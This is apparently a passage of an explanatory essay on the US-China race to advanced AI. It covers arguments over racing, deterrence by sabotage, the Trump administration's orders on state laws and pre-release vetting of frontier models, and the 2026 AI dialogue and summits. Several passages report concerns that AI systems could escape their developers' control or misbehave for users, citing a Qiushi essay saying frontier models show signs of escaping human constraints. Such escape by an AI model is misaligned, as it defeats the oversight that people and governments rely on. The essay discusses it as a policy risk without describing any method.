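Defenders also argue that it matters who wins. If someone builds and manages to control superintelligence, their values could shape the world for a very long time. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent, and his critics concede that this fear is reasonable. Vice President JD Vance said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and later offer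 to share the benefits with countries that turned democratic. By September 2026, Amodei too was calling for a slowdown.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. They answer that defenders of the race overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

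The choice also changes if an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the winner along with everyone else. Each country would then rather hold back, provided it could be sure its rival would too. The obstacle would be mistrust, which inspections and agreements can reduce. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side is tempted to cheat even on a partner it trusts completely.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the defenders' own assumptions are reasons not to race. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect a rival to take desperate measures to prevent it. In their view, a race would increase the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and would undermine the liberal democracy it is supposed to protect.

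The argument from values, like Trump's promise to have AI "pioneered first and best", works only if the winner keeps control of its AI. A defender of racing therefore has to be fairly optimistic about alignment, or at least believe that the leader would stop in time if alignment went badly.

### Would a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson also deny that AI is winner-take-all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the same view in December 2025, and *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, denies in its subtitle that either country can achieve "True Tech Dominance".

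Their main reason is that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computing time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese developers did this to its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When discoveries spread this fast, a leader that speeds up can speed up its competitors as well. Many customers also switch models when they find a cheaper or quicker one.

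Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment, where success depends on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire. This supports defenders who want America to keep its advantage in chips, but it lends little support to the claim that lighter regulation of AI companies would produce a lasting win.

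The defenders' best answer is that self-improving AI could widen even a small lead until nobody could close it. Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they add that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. But rivals would catch up only if the first system didn't pull away too quickly. Nobody knows how quickly it would pull away, and AI systems that write code already do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies.

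Both camps have reason to worry if a lead in AI leaks quickly to rivals. If rivals catch up within months, the extra time Aschenbrenner hopes a lead would provide also lasts only months, which may be too short to solve alignment. In the Armstrong model, a narrow gap between two hostile teams is the most dangerous situation. More hopefully, a temporary lead is a less valuable prize, so governments that understood this would have less reason to fear losing it.

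### Sabotage as a deterrent

If a lead in AI could become permanent, rivals would have every reason to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) used this idea to build a strategy that falls between racing and refusing to race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration that read "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, he and his co-authors warned that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage.

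The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals' security, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Its rivals suffer in both cases, so they would probably threaten to disrupt the project before it finished, for instance with cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The nuclear doctrine relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas here rivals would act before the superintelligence existed.

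On this view, declaring a race for "global dominance" is a mistake even for someone who wants America to stay ahead, because it gives China a reason to prepare an attack. Ordinary competition to use AI in the economy and the armed forces could continue.

The most serious doubt is whether the threat would stop anyone. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first country to reach AGI would gain so much that each side would rather launch an unfinished and unsafe system than wait for the other. Rendall and his co-authors question whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though they think either might risk it if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would let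 a rival turn its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilising measures can make the stand-off safer.

Specialists disagree even about whether faster AI development is destabilising. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains opposing views. Sarah Kreps argues that it could make relations between the great powers more stable, while Miles Brundage's contribution is titled "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster".

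Deterrence also depends on what each government believes. A country will risk sabotaging a rival only if it thinks the rival is close to a decisive advantage, and Beijing's public policy gives little sign that it expects superintelligence to provide one. So fear of Chinese sabotage is unlikely to restrain an American project for now. That could change if Chinese leaders began to take American talk of winning literally, but they would then also have a reason to start their own project.

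## Has the race framing left room for safety checks and for talks with China?

The Trump administration has fought state AI laws in the name of the AI race, but it has also forced an American company to withdraw its two most advanced models and agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Critics were therefore partly right when they predicted that a government set on winning the race would see every precaution as a handicap and refuse restraint.

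### State laws and the "one winner" argument

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump was relying on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national standard for Congress to pass, but Congress has not passed one.

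Trump explained his reasoning in the Oval Office that evening, at the signing catalogued as *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (Office of the Federal Register, 2025). He told reporters there was "only going to be one winner", probably the United States or China. He said Chinese companies could go to a single government for approval, while American ones might have to ask fifty. The order also connects regulation to winning the race: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

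The complaint about fifty approvals supports having one set of rules, which could be strict. Only the claim about a single winner supports weak rules, because if whoever comes second gets nothing, even a short delay for testing is too risky. Arbel and Tokson's evidence that AI discoveries spread to competitors within months counts against the single-winner claim, as do Trump's frequent statements that America is far ahead.

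This order is the critics' best evidence. Three months earlier, California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Congress had passed nothing like it, so by attacking state laws, the order threatened most of the binding safety rules that American frontier developers faced. But its main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms. New York's governor also signed a frontier safety law about a week later, despite the threat.

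### The June order and the withdrawn models

Six months later, in June 2026, the administration began restraining frontier developers itself. Trump signed an order that, according to the Brennan Center (2026), was meant to address the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. Under its "voluntary framework," developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, can work with the government to find and fix software flaws.

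The order states that it does not create a compulsory licensing system. A writer for Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and the order cites none. But export-control law already gave the Commerce Department powers over technology that reaches foreigners. On 12 June the department used those powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and its general-public version, Claude Fable 5.

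The Brennan Center calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a company with millions of customers cannot quickly check each one's nationality. The models became available again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

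Think tanks on the left and right both concluded that the framework is not voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left, calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right, says the order set up an involuntary system of approval before release. A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, takes the same view in its title.

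#### Safety, or security against rivals?

The public reasons for these measures were mostly about security. The June order concerns hacking, and the ban on Anthropic's models applied to foreign users. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a rival government, and keeping it from them protects both the public and the country's lead. The motives of safety and winning the race therefore overlap where the danger is misuse.

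Barring foreigners from using an AI system does not address the danger that people lose control of it, because it could still misbehave for its American users. Testing before release could help, but only if the testers look for such behaviour and can delay the release of a model that shows it. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the testing meets those conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details.

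The secrecy leaves basic questions open, including which models the framework covers. One simple test would be whether training a model took more than a set amount of computing power. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts this as a first filter but warns that developers can stay just under the threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with cheap further training. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. He thought the government had overreacted to predictable problems because it had dismissed the risks earlier and hired nobody to prepare for them.

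Khan's criticism suggests that the race framing did a subtler harm than critics predicted. The administration did act when a model alarmed it, but after a year of treating AI rules as helping China, it had no published standard to apply and had to improvise. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result in June as a series of interventions in particular companies "without clear rules". This is arguably worse for the companies than a law, because they can't know in advance what will satisfy the government.

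In June, others used the race argument against the White House. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory. The administration went ahead anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any delay loses the race. Its decision makes more sense if officials see the best models as strategic assets, a bit like advanced weapons, that a country should build quickly and then guard. A government with that view can race and restrict at the same time, and its restrictions will tend to reflect its fear of rivals more than its fear of the technology.

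### Trump's answer to calls for a slowdown

Trump's language changed less than his policy. On 23 July 2026, a year after his declaration, he still said that America led China "by a lot". In the following months he faced a more awkward challenge from the industry he had promised to help win.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. In the exchange that followed on 12 and 13 September, Trump blamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Employees of AI companies also issued a statement asking Washington to help pace AI progress.

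It makes sense to address such a request to the government because a rule that binds every American developer removes the fear of losing out to domestic competitors, though competition from China would remain. A sceptic could fairly suspect a leading company of wanting a slowdown to keep its rivals from catching up. That motive explains the employees' statement less well, since staff of competing companies would not all gain from the same slowdown.

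"Whoever wins AI wins" repeats the December argument about a single winner. Taken literally, it rules out slowing down at any point, however large the lead. Yet Trump had claimed a large lead only seven weeks earlier. He has never said how far ahead America would have to be before it could give up some of that lead for safety.

#### "Super intelligence"

In his July 2025 speech, Trump complained about the word "artificial", and in September 2026 he made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred name for AI.

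The change matters to anyone following AI policy because researchers already reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. A federal document about "SI" may now concern a customer-service chatbot. A reader could easily assume that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China is about the systems safety advocates fear most, when the name covers all AI. The new term also leaves officials without a distinct word for superintelligence in the older sense, which makes it harder for them to discuss.

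### What the September summit produced

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Trump's remark about winning. The two governments had agreed in principle to hold talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to China Daily's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said that a first conversation took place during trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Biden's officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, so the New York conversation was the first only under the trade mechanism.

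At the summit, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct line between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis.

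The White House presented these as achievements of a "historic" visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported "no major breakthroughs", though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition among the hard questions the leaders left unresolved. Berkowitz observed that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

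These accounts are compatible. The governments agreed to talk and put off deciding what about. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said as much in a piece that Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short, so the specifics would wait until November. The commentary then listed what a working system would need:

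- a shared definition of a major risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
- a list of incidents that each side must report, with deadlines
- agreement on what information to share, and on what happens if a government fails to report

The last item is the hardest, because a country whose AI system has escaped its developers' control may not want its main rival to know, particularly if the system came from a military project. A hotline is useful in such a case only if the two sides have already agreed when they must use it.

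ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' published texts, which differ in small ways. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but China's announcement a day later used "AI".

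Trump limited what the dialogue could achieve. At the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. This closely fits the critics' prediction, because he was willing to open a line for emergencies, which does not hurt America's position in the race, but unwilling to accept a rule that might hurt it.

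### What Chinese officials say about the risk

Chinese official statements have become harder to reconcile with the argument, often made by defenders of the race, that restraint is pointless because China would not reciprocate. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

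China's official language on AI cooperation with the United States became more explicit in 2026. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a security conference in Munich. Shortly before the May summit, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily named "increasingly apparent" AI safety risks as a challenge that the two countries share, the newsletter aisafetychina reported. After the September summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

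In November, an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

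An essay does not commit Beijing to a policy, and China has an interest in restraint that has nothing to do with safety. Its best models are some months behind America's, so an American slowdown would help it catch up. But a government that is behind, and says publicly that the technology could escape control, is also more likely to agree to limits than one that expects to win. Washington could test whether Beijing is sincere by proposing a specific limit that both sides could check, but it has not publicly done so.

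### Shenzhen and the missing round of talks

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said on 10 November that Trump's next meeting with Xi, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as planned for that month. Abiri proposed that the governments now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to what Bessent said he expected, though American officials would struggle to compare methods with China while keeping their own testing framework secret at home.

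The Shenzhen meeting did produce a pledge about military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same answer, he said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, another Reuters story). The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might let that drone act alone as long as a person had approved the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a week later that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

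Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge is much broader and vaguer. It would also be hard to verify, because an inspector who looks at a weapon can't easily tell how much of its software's advice a commander questions. Still, it is the clearest case so far of the two leaders accepting a limit on AI while they compete over it. Bessent insisted that the competition would not affect the pledge.

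The talks produced less on civilian AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". If these have any content, they would go beyond Trump's position in September. It also reports Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition. After the renaming, they could have been discussing machines that outthink humanity or AI in general.

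The competition continued before and after the meeting. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. Afterwards Bessent said that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using to break into computer systems. The *Qiushi* essay, published the same month, described the technology itself as the danger. If two governments disagree about this, one will mainly want an incident channel to warn of attacks, and the other will mainly want it to warn of AI systems that their developers can no longer control.

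Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to settle.
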